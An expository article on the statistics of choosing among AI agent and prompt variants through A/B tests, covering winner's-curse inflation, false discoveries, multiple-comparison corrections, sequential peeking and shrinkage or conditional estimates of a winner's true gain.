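Luck explains only part of the difference between the summed gains and the holdout result. Two features may do the same job, so launching both gains little more than launching one, and some effects fade as users get used to a change. A holdout uses the same metric as the tests, so if a feature raised engagement through extra clicks that annoyed users, the holdout would still show the gain.

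### Small tests with large results

How much an experiment overstates its gain depends heavily on its statistical power, the chance that it gives a significant result when there is a real effect of a certain size. *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test* (Kohavi, 2023) uses a test of the wording on a website button as an example. About 22,000 visitors saw each version, and 0.91% of those who saw the original clicked on the button. A true lift of 5%, a typical size for such changes, would raise the click rate to about 0.96%. The test would have had only 7.3% power to detect a lift of that size. Reaching the usual 80% would have taken 688,000 visitors for each version.

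Kohavi then simulated 10,000 experiments with this true lift. Among the significant results, the average measured lift was 23%, or 4.6 times the true one. With so few visitors, only measured lifts of about 19% or more are significant.

Spotify's online lesson *The winner's curse* gives an average overestimate of only about 13% at 80% power. The same calculation gives a factor of 1.4 at 50% power and about 2.3 at 20%. Amazon's factor of 2.4 would correspond to about 18% power if all its features had the same true effect and had to reach 5% significance, which is a simplification.

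An experiment planned for 80% power reaches it only if the true effect is at least as large as the planners assumed. If the effect is half that size, power falls to 29% and significant results are about 1.85 times too large on average. A team also cannot tell afterwards whether its own result is inflated. In an example from Spotify's lesson, a measured gain of 3% could be a lucky result for a change worth 0.6% or a slightly unlucky one for a change worth 4%.

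### Winners with no effect

Sometimes the whole measured gain is noise. In *False Discovery in A/B Testing* (2022), Berman and Van den Bulte studied 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform. Using three statistical methods, they estimated that changes with no true effect produced 18% to 25% of the results significant at the 5% level and 28% to 37% of those significant at the 10% level.

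These shares are much higher than 5% or 10% because about 70% of the tested changes did nothing. If 700 of 1,000 tests at the 5% level involve changes with no effect, about 35 of those 700 will be significant by chance. If the tests also detect half of the 300 real effects, or 150, then 35 of the 185 significant results, or 19%, are false. If they detected all 300, the false share would still be about 10%. If only 30% of the changes did nothing, it would fall to 4%, even with tests that detected only half of the real effects.

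Very small tests are much worse. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022, *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*) discuss a published test in which 3 of 82 visitors signed up or bought something on the old page and 12 of 75 did so on the new one. The reported lift was 337%, with a p-value of 0.009. They estimate the test's power at about 3%. Even if a third of a company's ideas are good, the highest success rate they found in published figures, a significant result from such a test has a 63% chance of being false.

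Experimenters can add to the problem by watching the results and stopping a test when they look good. Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, estimated that about 73% of experimenters stopped a test just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. Among the tests stopped this way, the share of false discoveries rose from 33% to 40%. A company that accepts a false winner may also stop looking and miss a real improvement. The researchers estimated this loss at an average of 1.95% in lift.

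### From product features to agents

None of these company studies gives a separate figure for AI agents. The agent tests described earlier were mostly single launches, so they can't provide a total like Amazon's. The nearest equivalent is T-Tech's retest, in which the chosen agent's lead over the old bot shrank by about a sixth, probably only partly because of luck.

T-Tech's overstatement was modest because replacing a scripted bot with an AI agent is a very large change. With thousands of customers on each side, a 20-point gain is almost certain to be significant, so selection adds little to it. Most later changes to an agent are much smaller. If a new prompt has a true gain of 1 point, a test with 1,000 conversations on each side has about 7% power, much like the test of Kohavi's button. When the measured gain is significant, it averages 4.9 points. The company would need about 33,000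 conversations on each side to reach 80% power.

A lift in an agent's resolution rate is nevertheless easier to detect than the same relative lift in a click rate. Kohavi's button test needed 688,000 visitors per version to detect a 5% lift because fewer than one visitor in a hundred clicked. Raising a resolution rate from 70% to 73.5% is also a 5% lift, but detecting it at the same power takes about 2,600 conversations per version. Repeat customers and unreliable graders would raise that number. Rare outcomes such as formal complaints require samples closer in size to those in the button test.

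Agent tests also tend to be short, like T-Tech's nine-day trial, and they get far less traffic than Microsoft's experiments, which involve millions of users. Teams under pressure to ship a new model may be especially tempted to stop a test when the numbers look good.

The ease of producing variants could matter more. A program can write dozens of prompts overnight, and many may make no difference. If 90% of 1,000 tested prompts do nothing and the tests detect half of the useful ones, 45 of the 95 significant results are false. The share of false results may also rise as an agent matures, since Berman and colleagues expect most challengers to a well-optimized default to have no effect.

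Corrections like Amazon's will also be harder to apply to agents. Deng and colleagues say that these methods typically need at least 50 to 100 past experiments to estimate how much true effects vary. A team with a new agent has no such archive, and experiments on last year's model may not predict effects on this year's. Corrections for the total gain also assume that the gains from individual changes add up, but the value of a prompt or tool can depend on the model. It is therefore safer to measure the total gain directly by keeping the original configuration running on a small random share of traffic for as long as its model remains available.

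## What corrections for multiple comparisons do

Keeping the original agent running shows what a year of launches achieved, but the team still has to decide on each launch as it comes up. The usual rule is to launch a variant if its gain over the incumbent is statistically significant. This rule becomes unreliable when there are many variants. If a company tests 20 variants that are no better than the incumbent, each at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

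$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

Teams launch a variant only if it shows a gain, so the tests here are one-sided. A variant's p-value is the chance that a variant exactly as good as the incumbent would show at least as large a gain by luck. The variant passes at the 5% level if its p-value is 0.05 or less. With 1,000 conversations each for the variant and the incumbent, the standard error of a gain is 2.05 points, so a variant needs a measured gain of about 3.4 points to pass.

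### Two error rates

Call a variant useless if its true value is no higher than the incumbent's. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the chance that at least one useless variant passes. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of useless variants among those that pass. If $R$ variants pass and $V$ of them are useless,

$$\text{FWER}=P(V\ge 1),\qquad \text{FDR}=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right].$$

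The maximum in the denominator sets the share to zero when nothing passes. The two rates are equal if all the variants are useless, but differ when some are good. For example, if ten variants pass every time and one of the ten is always useless, the FWER is 100% and the FDR is 10%.

A team that will launch a single variant should normally control the family-wise error rate. The false discovery rate suits a team that sends a batch of promising prompts on to another test, where a few useless ones do little harm.

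### Three procedures on six p-values

Suppose the company tests six variants, A to F, with the results below. The last three columns give the largest p-value each variant can have and still pass at an overall level of 5%.

| Variant | Measured gain (points) | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.4 | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| B | 4.8 | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
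| C | 3.9 | 0.027 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| D | 3.8 | 0.031 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| E | 3.5 | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| F | −0.4 | 0.58 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, A to E all pass.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, here six, and passes every variant whose p-value is at or below the result, 0.83%. Only A passes. Each useless variant has at most a 0.83% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is at most six times that, or 5%, however the tests are correlated.

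Holm's procedure also limits the FWER, but it relaxes the limit as it goes:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its limit. Everything before it passes.

A and B pass, and the procedure stops at C. The guarantee still holds. For example, if four of the six variants are useless, Holm's procedure has passed at most two variants, the good ones, when it reaches the first useless one, so the limit is at most 0.05/4. The chance that any of the four useless variants has a p-value that low is at most 5%. Holm's procedure passes everything that Bonferroni's does and needs no extra assumptions, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity.

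The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the FDR instead:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $i$-th smallest with $i\times 0.05/6$.
3. Find the last p-value that is within its limit. That variant and all those before it pass.

D is the last to meet its limit, so A to D pass, even though C missed its own limit. The reasoning is that if all six variants were useless, on average about 6 × 0.033 = 0.2 would have p-values below D's limit, which is 5% of the four that pass. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation, including the correlation that comes from comparing every variant with the same incumbent.

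These corrections greatly reduce statistical power. With 20 variants, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025, and a variant needs a measured gain of 5.8 points to meet it. In the running example, the best of the 20 agents has a true gain of about 1.9 points over an average incumbent, so it would pass only about 3% of the time.

### Many variants against one incumbent

The 64% at the start applies to independent tests, but all 20 gains are measured against the same incumbent result, so they share its random error. With groups of equal size, any two measured gains have a correlation of 0.5. False positives then tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one falls from 64% to about 34%.

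Dunnett's test, published in 1955, makes use of this correlation. Once the incumbent's luck is fixed, the variants' scores are independent, so the chance that all $K$ stay below a limit is a $K$-th power. Averaging over the incumbent's luck $G$, which has a standard normal distribution, gives the chance that at least one of $K$ useless variants gains more than $c$ standard errors:

$$1-\mathbb{E}_G\!\left[\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2}\,c-G\right)^K\right].$$

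The company picks the $c$ that makes this 5%. For 20 variants, $c$ is about 2.64, which gives a threshold of 5.4 points instead of Bonferroni's 5.8. For the six variants in the table, $c$ is 2.29 and the threshold is 4.7 points, so A and B both pass.

Deng, Li and Guo (2014), in *Statistical Inference in Two-Stage Online Controlled Experiments with Treatment Selection and Validation*, describe a more general version for Microsoft's search engine Bing. They estimate how the measured gains vary together, simulate many tests in which no variant has any effect, and record the largest gain in each. The actual winner's gain must exceed 95% of these simulated maxima. If it does, they remove that variant and repeat the test on the rest. Bing commonly ran the winner against the control a second time, and they warn against multiplying the two p-values and treating the product as a p-value. When the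 variant has no effect, the product is 0.1 or less 33% of the time.

### Which variants could be the best

A team that has no incumbent, or has already decided to switch, instead needs to know which variant is best. Multiple comparisons with the best (MCB) produces a set of candidates. It treats each variant in turn as the control and drops it if some other variant beats it by more than Dunnett's margin. Since no variant is truly better than the best one, MCB drops the best one at most 5% of the time.

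With 20 agents and 1,000 conversations each, the margin is about 5.4 points, and the set would typically contain about 18 of the 20. Even a set this large can help the company choose, because if it contains the cheapest agent, the company has no good evidence that a more expensive one would do better.

*The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) applied multiple comparisons with the best (MCB) to data modeled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. When the researchers redrew the prompts at random, the reported winner was the best model only 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the task. The MCB sets included the best model at least 95% of the time, but they contained between 8 and 35 models. These results show how uncertain first place is more than how much performance is lost by choosing the reported winner, which may be small when the models are close.

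Agent rankings have the same problem. On SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues could not separate the top 13 of 173 entries, and each of the two tied leaders had only about a 30% chance of leading again if the tasks were redrawn. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) examined all 45 pairs among the benchmark's top ten, requiring a lead of at least 2 points and a 95% interval that excluded zero. Five pairs gave a clear and stable result before correction for the 45 comparisons, and none did afterward.

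### Checking results every day

Checking a running test raises the false positive rate only if the team would stop and launch when the result looks good. Successive looks share most of their data, so the rate grows more slowly than with separate tests. Ten evenly spaced looks raise the false positive rate of an ordinary two-sided 5% test to about 19%, compared with 40% for ten independent tests. *How Not To Run an A/B Test* says that a team planning ten looks should use a threshold of 1% to get a true rate of 5%. If the test has no end date, the rate approaches 100%, because noise will eventually push the result past any fixed threshold, as Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) point out in *Always Valid Inference*.

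*Bayesian Predictive Probabilities for Online Experimentation* (2025) applied several stopping rules to 345 product experiments after seven days and compared the results with those at day 14. A rule with no adjustment for peeking would have launched 78 changes, 50 of which had no significant effect by day 14. Some of those 50 may have had small real effects, so 50 is an upper estimate of the number of mistakes.

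An always-valid p-value lets a team use the results so far to decide when to stop a test without raising the false positive rate. Under Johari and colleagues' definition, a variant with no effect has at most a 5% chance of having a p-value of 0.05 or less when the test ends, no matter how the team chose when to stop. Tests with this property are also called anytime-valid.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, build such tests from imaginary bets. Suppose the new agent and the incumbent attempt the same tasks in random order. A gambler starts with one dollar and stakes a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of his money on the new agent each time. Let $Z_t$ be 1 if only the new agent solves task $t$, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 otherwise. For tasks drawn from an unlimited supply, his wealth is

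$$W_t=W_{t-1}(1+\lambda Z_t).$$

If the new agent is no better, the bets are fair or worse, and the chance that he ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check after every task and stop when he reaches 20 dollars. With $\lambda=0.25$ and 60 tasks that exactly one of the two agents solved, the new agent must have solved at least 40 of them for him to have 20 dollars. An ordinary test with a single planned look at those 60 tasks would require only 37.

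Correcting for the number of variants does not correct for the number of times a team checks the results. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally good models and checked their ranking 200 times. With Holm's correction, the ranking contained a false statement at some point in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the underlying test. The betting method produced such an error in 1.6% of runs. It also lets a team drop weak candidates early. On one large benchmark, it determined which of 395 models were in the top three using 6.2% of the full evaluation.

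Correcting for multiple comparisons usually requires more traffic. In *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) report that Adobe's anytime-valid method needs two to three times the sample of an ordinary test to reach the same power. Of 2,089 tests on Adobe's platform, 901 were significant under ordinary analysis with peeking, and 308 of those were not significant under the anytime-valid method. Some of the 308 were probably real effects that the stricter method missed.

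A team with a fixed deadline can do better by planning when to check its results. In *Let Them Peek*, Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) tried this on about 2,000 experiments at Meta. Their rule stopped an experiment, from the fifth day on, if its final result had become predictable enough. Experiments took 8 days on average instead of 14, and error rates were consistent with the planned limits. The researchers warn that people must obey the rule. A team that ignores a signal to abandon a variant and keeps collecting data gives that variant extra chances to pass.

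Automatically written variants are harder to correct for, because nobody knows at the start how many there will be. *Always-On Experimentation* (Sandoval, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses betting tests in an experiment that never closes. The team running it can add or remove variants at any time, as long as it uses only past data to decide and keeps a control group running throughout. The method limits the FDR over the whole stream of variants.

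### What a corrected p-value leaves out

A correction changes which variants pass, but not their measured gains. In the table, variant A has a gain of 5.4 points before and after every correction.

A stricter significance threshold exaggerates the surviving gains more, because it lowers the power. A variant with a true gain of 2 points has an average measured gain of 4.6 points when it passes at the ordinary 5% level, and 6.6 points when it passes at the Bonferroni threshold for 20 variants. Stopping early on a good result also inflates the estimate, even when the stopping rule is valid, as Perini and colleagues note. A team that wants a forecast therefore needs an adjusted estimate as well as a corrected p-value.

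The corrections also depend on counting every comparison, but engineers seldom record a prompt as a test if they drop it after a few hours of poor results. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) lists ways analysts inflate their errors without running more experiments, such as choosing the metric or the user segment after seeing the results. Six useless variants, four metrics and five customer segments make 120 comparisons, and about six will pass at the 5% level by luck.

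Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, ask how many unreported attempts there could have been for a result to remain significant. Their reference case is Meta, which privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on one platform before a release. Variants of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so 27 of them are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones in the scenarios they consider. In the table above, A's result would remain significant with up to 12 attempts in all under Bonferroni's correction and about 20 under Dunnett's. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 of 394 leads over the next-ranked model were too small to be significant even if nobody had tried any hidden variants.

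Yang and Chen's guarantee does not cover candidates written in response to earlier scores on the same benchmark. Automatic improvement loops generate candidates this way, so they need their own acceptance rules.

None of these procedures detects metric gaming or grader errors. Huang reports that on AgentRewardBench, a collection of graded agent runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first according to human experts' labels, while GPT-4o ranked first according to an automatic judge's labels.

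### False positives or expected loss

Some statisticians would object that false positives are the wrong thing to limit. Suppose a team has to deploy some agent and switching has no downside. Launching a variant that is only as good as the current agent does no harm, but rejecting a better one forgoes the improvement. To minimize its expected regret, the team should choose the agent with the highest expected true value, whatever its p-value.

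The difference can be large. Suppose the true gains of new variants average zero, with a standard deviation $s$ of 1 point, and the company tests one variant at a time. If it launches whenever the measured gain exceeds $c$, its average true improvement per test is

$$\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\text{SE}^2}}\;\varphi\!\left(\frac{c}{\sqrt{s^2+\text{SE}^2}}\right),$$

where SE is 2.05 points and $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. Launching every variant with a positive measured gain yields 0.17 points per test. Waiting for 5% significance yields 0.06 points, and using the Bonferroni limit for 20 variants yields less than 0.01. *Profit over Proxies* (2025), which proposes a decision framework of this kind for tests with several variants, complains that significance testing leaves companies to choose between slow experiments and unreliable peeking.

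Defenders of error control reply that engineers have to maintain each new agent and retest whatever depends on it, and that the agent may fail in rare ways that the resolution rate doesn't show. Maharaj and colleagues found in simulations that an expected-loss rule did not keep false positives at 5%. They acknowledge that such rules aren't designed to do so, but they consider the 5% limit valuable for a platform with many kinds of users.

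The two positions are closer than they look, because the expected loss can include a launch cost. In the example, a variant's expected true gain is its measured gain divided by 5.2. If a launch costs the equivalent of 0.65 points of resolution rate, the company should launch only above a measured gain of 3.4 points, which is the ordinary 5% limit. The average quality of new variants matters just as much. If they are 1 point worse than the incumbent on average, the company should wait for a measured gain of 4.2 points even if launching costs nothing. The number of variants does not affect this calculation, because shrinkage already accounts for luck.

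Expected loss is therefore the better guide for a team that knows its launch costs and has a record of past tests. The record matters because success rates vary so much. Kohavi and colleagues cite success rates of 33% for ideas at Microsoft and 8% for those at Airbnb's search team. With 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, about 6% of significant improvements would be false at Microsoft's rate and 26% at Airbnb's. A team with a new agent usually knows neither its costs nor its success rate, so a limit on false positives is a reasonable default. Airbnb's search team set a stricter significance level of 0.01 and reran any experiment with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.10 to get fresh data.

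## Estimating what the winner is really worth

A team needs to know the size of the winner's gain to justify a more expensive model or to forecast next quarter's resolution rate. The most direct way to estimate it is to measure the winner again on fresh data, which also helps the team decide whether to launch. If traffic is scarce, the team can instead correct the original score by shrinkage, by a calculation that accounts for this agent having won, or by resampling.

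### Measuring the winner again

Luck in the first test can't carry over to conversations that weren't used to choose the winner. In the running example of 20 agents with 1,000 conversations each, the company could choose the winner on a random half of the conversations and measure it on the other half. The measurement would be right on average, but the choice would be worse. The standard error of each score would rise from 1.45 to 2.05 points, and the winner's true lead over the average agent would therefore fall from 1.1 to 0.8 points. Most of the second half would also be wasted, since 9,500 of its 10,000 conversations belong to agents that lost.

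*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) found a similar loss in simulations modeled on JOBSTART, an American trial of job training at 13 sites. Choosing the best site using half the data instead of all of it lowered the chosen site's average effect on earnings by more than a quarter.

Cross-fitting wastes less data. As in Netflix's estimates, the company uses each half of the data once to pick a winner and once to measure the other half's winner, then averages the two results. But the forecast is slightly too low because each winner is picked using only half the data. In the running example, the cross-fitted lead averages 0.8 points, while the agent that wins on all the data has a true lead of 1.1.

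A rerun uses traffic better than a split because it tests only the winner and the incumbent. Suppose the company uses 12,000 of its 20,000 conversations for a first test, with 600 for each agent, and then gives the winner and the incumbent 4,000 each. The winner's true lead is about 0.9 points, and its gain over the incumbent has a standard error of 1.0 points. With a split, which leaves 500 conversations on each side, the standard error would be 2.9 points. Small gains are still hard to confirm, since detecting a true gain of 1.1 points with 80% power would take about 27,000 conversations on each side.

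Deng and colleagues worked out in 2014 how Bing could use the first test as well as the rerun. The first test usually screened two to five candidates, sometimes ten, and analysts often ignored its data once they had the rerun. The 2014 method combines both stages in a weighted average,

$$\Delta_c = w\,\max_i \Delta_i + (1-w)\,\Delta^*,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is candidate $i$'s measured gain in the screening, $\Delta^*$ is the winner's gain in the rerun, and $w$ is larger when the screening is more precise. The maximum contains luck, so the analyst simulates many two-stage tests of useless candidates to see how large $\Delta_c$ becomes by chance. In a simulation with ten equally good candidates, the combined test detected the gain 81% of the time, compared with about 68% for the rerun alone.

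To estimate the size of the gain, the analyst subtracts the expected luck from the screening result and averages the corrected result with the rerun. With equal weights, this average is more accurate than the rerun alone as long as the corrected result's mean squared error is less than three times the rerun's.

The design assumes that each variant has the same effect in both stages. This assumption fails if the first stage changes how people behave in the second. In a support test, for example, a customer who got a wrong answer in the first stage might immediately ask for a person in the second. Most such effects at Bing faded within a few weeks, but some lasted for months. Using different users in each stage avoids the problem but leaves less traffic for both. The rerun also provides fresh data for only one choice, which becomes a serious limit when a team keeps reusing the same task set.

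### Shrinking the score

Shrinkage needs no extra traffic. It relies on the assumption that the variants' true values come from a common distribution, which statisticians call the prior. In empirical Bayes methods, the analyst estimates the prior from the data:

1. Calculate the variance of the 20 scores. In the running example it is 3.1 on average.
2. Subtract the noise variance, which follows from the sample size and is 2.1 here. The remainder, 1.0, estimates $s^2$, the variance of the true values.
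3. Multiply each agent's lead over the average by $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$, or 1/3.1.

The winner's measured lead of 3.3 points again shrinks to an estimated 1.1 points. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s^2e^2/(s^2+e^2)} \approx 0.82$ points, so a 95% interval for the true lead runs from about −0.6 to 2.7 points.

The second step is the weakest because, with only 20 agents, the variance of the scores typically fluctuates by about 1.0 between tests, which is as large as $s^2$. In about 15% of such tests, the remainder would be zero or negative, and the company would conclude that all its agents were equally good. A large archive of past tests gives a steadier estimate.

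Tweedie's formula shows how the correction depends on the shape of the prior:

$$\text{corrected score} = \text{measured score} + e^2 \times \text{slope of } \ln f.$$

Here $f$ is the curve showing how common each measured score is, and the correction uses the slope of its logarithm at the measured score. Above the peak, higher scores are rarer, so the slope is negative and the correction lowers the score. The faster the curve falls, the more likely a high score was a lucky result for an ordinary variant. With normal distributions, the slope at a lead of 3.3 points is −3.3/3.1, or −1.06. Multiplying by the noise variance of 2.1 gives −2.2, so the corrected lead is again 1.1.

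If a few changes have very large effects, the curve has fat tails, meaning it falls more slowly at the extremes. Large measured gains then need less correction than a normal prior implies. For such cases, Deng and colleagues' study of Microsoft's experiments uses the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the bell curve. With $s$ at 1 point, both priors shrink a measured lead of 3.3 points to 1.1. But a lead of 10 points shrinks to 3.2 under the normal prior and only to 7.0 under the Laplace prior, because the Laplace correction never exceeds $\sqrt{2}\,e^2/s$, about 3 points here. Earlier work by Eduardo Azevedo and others also found fat tails in the effects of product changes.

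Deng and colleagues compared the priors on more than 1,000 Microsoft experiments, each with at least a million users. They fitted the priors on half of the experiments. In the other half, they split each experiment's users into two groups, corrected the estimate from one group and compared it with the effect measured in the other. Their best prior assumed a mix of changes with no effect, changes with small, normally distributed effects, and occasional breakthroughs whose effects follow a Laplace distribution. For the 68 engagement results that were significant at the 5% level, this prior reduced the typical error by 48%, compared with 14% for a normal prior.

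Shrinking estimates with a normal prior can even make them less accurate. In one of their simulations, 90% of changes had no effect and the rest had fat-tailed effects. For results with a p-value below 0.01, the typical error after normal shrinkage was nearly twice the error with no correction, because applying the same shrinkage factor to every result reduced the estimates of the few real breakthroughs far too much.

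Agent tests may well look like this simulation. If 19 of 20 variants reword one prompt and the last uses a new model, the new model's score should not be pulled all the way towards the rewordings' average score.

A team with no archive can still make a rough correction. Deng and colleagues suggest guessing the share of changes that have any effect, then using a known limit on how strongly a p-value can support a real effect. If $P$ is the probability that the effect is real and $p$ is the two-sided p-value,

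$$\frac{P}{1-P} \le \frac{\text{prior odds}}{-2.718\,p\ln p}.$$

The corrected gain is $P$ times the measured one. Suppose the team thinks one change in eight has an effect, which means odds of 1 to 7. With 1,000 conversations on each side, a gain of 5.3 points has a p-value of 0.01, so $P$ is at most 0.53 and the corrected gain at most 2.8 points. The method's accuracy depends heavily on the guessed odds. On the same 68 results, it reduced the typical error by 40%, but by only 14% with even odds.

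### Whether a Bayesian needs to correct for selection

The shrinkage calculation doesn't use the fact that the agent won. An agent with a measured lead of 3.3 points gets an estimate of 1.1 whether it came first or fifth, and whether it was compared with four other agents or 99, as long as the prior is the same. Statisticians have long argued about whether it makes sense to ignore how the agent was selected.

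Deng and colleagues call Bayesian methods immune to post-selection bias because the posterior, which is the distribution of the true values given the scores, already takes every score into account. The scores determine which configuration wins, so learning the winner's identity doesn't change the posterior.

The statistician Philip Dawid pointed out in 1994 that a Bayesian with a flat prior, who considers every true value equally plausible, doesn't shrink the scores at all and, by the argument above, sees no need to correct the winner's lead for selection. In the running example, she would report a lead of 3.3 points, and her forecasts would be 2.2 points too high on average. Stephen Senn, and later Jiannan Lu and Alex Deng, revisited this paradox. The usual answer is that the problem lies in the flat prior, which implies that the agents' true values are so far apart that the top scorer is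 almost always the best agent. If that were true, the top score would need no correction.

This answer depends on the prior. Andrews and colleagues point out that the Bayesian guarantee holds on average over true values drawn from the assumed prior. For other true values, the estimates can be too high or too low. If the company assumes that $s$ is 1 point when it is really 0.5, it will report an average lead of 0.9 points for winners whose true lead averages 0.3. If $s$ is really 2, the same assumption will lead it to report an average of 1.5 points when the true average is 3.0.

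The shape of the prior can matter just as much. Andrews and colleagues simulated picking the best neighborhoods in each of 50 urban areas, based on estimates of how much American children from poor families earn as adults, depending on the neighborhood where they grew up. Intervals from a normal prior should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but they did so between 1% and a little over 80% of the time, depending on the area. They did worse on average where the normal prior fitted badly.

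Bayesians are right that shrunken forecasts need no further correction if the prior is correct. In practice nobody knows whether it is, but a team can check the prior by rerunning some of its winners. If the prior is good, the shrunken forecasts will match the reruns on average.

### Allowing for the fact that this agent won

Andrews and colleagues developed a correction that needs no prior. Take two agents with 1,000 conversations each, and suppose that A scores 71% and B scores 70%. A wins only if it beats B. So among all the tests in which B scores 70% and A wins, A's scores follow a bell curve with everything below 70% cut off, known as a truncated normal distribution. If A's true rate is $\mu$, the winner's score is $x$ and the loser's is $y$, the chance that A scores at least $x$, given that it won, is

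$$\frac{\Phi\big((\mu-x)/e\big)}{\Phi\big((\mu-y)/e\big)}.$$

The corrected estimate is the value of $\mu$ that makes this chance one half. It is median-unbiased, meaning it is equally likely to be too high or too low. A 95% interval runs between the values of $\mu$ that make the chance 2.5% and 97.5%. With more than two agents, $y$ is the runner-up's score.

The table applies the method to three possible scores for A, with B at 70% each time. All figures are percentages.

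| A's score | Ordinary interval | Conditional estimate | Conditional interval | Hybrid estimate | Hybrid interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.0 | 70.2 to 75.8 | 73.0 | 69.6 to 75.8 | 73.0 | 69.6 to 75.9 |
| 71.0 | 68.2 to 73.8 | 70.1 | 63.0 to 73.7 | 70.1 | 66.7 to 73.8 |
| 70.2 | 67.4 to 73.0 | 63.1 | 31.4 to 72.0 | 66.1 | 65.8 to 72.1 |

When A is clearly ahead, the correction hardly changes its estimate. When A barely wins, the correction gives an absurd result, with an estimate 7 points below the losing agent's score and an interval more than 40 points wide. This happens because the method treats B's score as a fixed threshold that A had to beat. An agent that usually scores far below the threshold will rarely beat it, and then only by very little. A tiny margin is therefore evidence of a low true rate, but it gives little information about how low. A Bayesian would avoid this result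 by assuming that the two agents are probably similar, which the conditional method does not assume.

Andrews and colleagues limit the width of the conditional interval with a hybrid method. They first calculate an interval wide enough to hold for all the agents at once with 99.5% probability, which here extends 4.4 points on either side of the winner's score. They then repeat the conditional calculation assuming that the true rate lies inside this interval, so the hybrid interval can never be wider than the first one. In the neighborhood data, the average width was 1.1 percentile points for ordinary intervals, 3.6 for hybrid ones and 21.5 for conditional ones. The average estimated benefit of the chosen neighborhoods fell from 12.3 percentile points to 10.3 with the hybrid method and 8.2 with the conditional one.

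In return, the hybrid interval is right at least 95% of the time only on average over all possible winners, not necessarily for each winner. In slides also called *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2022) explain when this matters, using the example of a new treatment that rarely beats the control. An interval could be right 95% of the time overall and still be far too optimistic in the few cases where the new treatment wins. A team that cares mainly about those cases, because it replaces its incumbent only then, has a reason to accept the wider conditional interval. Andrews and colleagues otherwise recommend the hybrid.

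Both methods assume that the scores are roughly normal and that the team picked the highest one. If an engineer passed over the top scorer because its transcripts looked odd, the truncated curve no longer describes how the winner was chosen. Deng and colleagues raise the same problem with a related method that conditions on passing a significance threshold, because experimenters often change their thresholds as they go. On Microsoft's 68 engagement results, the threshold method cut the typical error by 39%, but its intervals were more than twice as wide as the ordinary ones.

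A conditional correction can also show that luck was not the problem. In the JOBSTART trial, the San Jose site raised earnings by more than $6,500 per person over two years, while the other 12 sites had little effect. The government then tried to copy San Jose's program at 12 new sites, where measured earnings fell by $1,135. The winner's curse explains little of this drop, because San Jose had been so far ahead that the correction changed its estimate by at most $3, and the difference between the two trials remained significant. The program's success probably depended on local conditions, such as close ties to employers. A team whose winning agent disappoints in another country or product can use the same check before blaming luck.

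### Resampling the test

Resampling methods repeat the selection on a computer to estimate how much luck raised the winner's score. In the standard version, the bootstrap, the analyst draws 1,000 conversations at random from each agent's original 1,000, allowing repeats, and picks the winner again. The analyst records how far the new winner's resampled score exceeds its original score, averages this excess over a few hundred rounds, and subtracts the average from the original winner's score.

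The bootstrap treats the measured scores as the true values. Noise has already spread those scores out, so the simulated races are less close than the real one was. In the running example, the bootstrap removes about 1.7 of the 2.2 points of overstatement on average. Deng and colleagues found at Bing that a similar simulation left little bias but made the estimate noisier. It did more harm than good when one candidate was clearly ahead, and they got better results by predicting the bias from the gap between the top two scores. Drawing fewer conversations in each round makes the simulated races closer, but it can lower the winner's estimate too much, and Berman and colleagues note that there is no theoretical guidance on the best number to draw.

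Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, apply resampling to automatic prompt search. Their method, SIREN, starts when the search has ended and works as follows:

1. Freeze the shortlist of prompts that the search produced, and take a pool of tasks that the search never used.
2. Split the pool at random into two halves. Score every prompt on the first half and give each one a weight that rises with its score.
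3. Score the prompts on the second half and calculate their weighted average.
4. Repeat with ten random splits and average the results.
5. Calculate a confidence interval by randomly reweighting the tasks 2,000 times. The calculation counts a task's effect on the prompts' weights as well as on their final scores.

Smooth weights make the intervals more reliable when two prompts are nearly tied. If a method instead picks a single winner in each split, a tiny change in the scores can switch the winner. In simulations of near ties, 95% intervals based on a single winner contained the right value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for intervals based on smooth weights.

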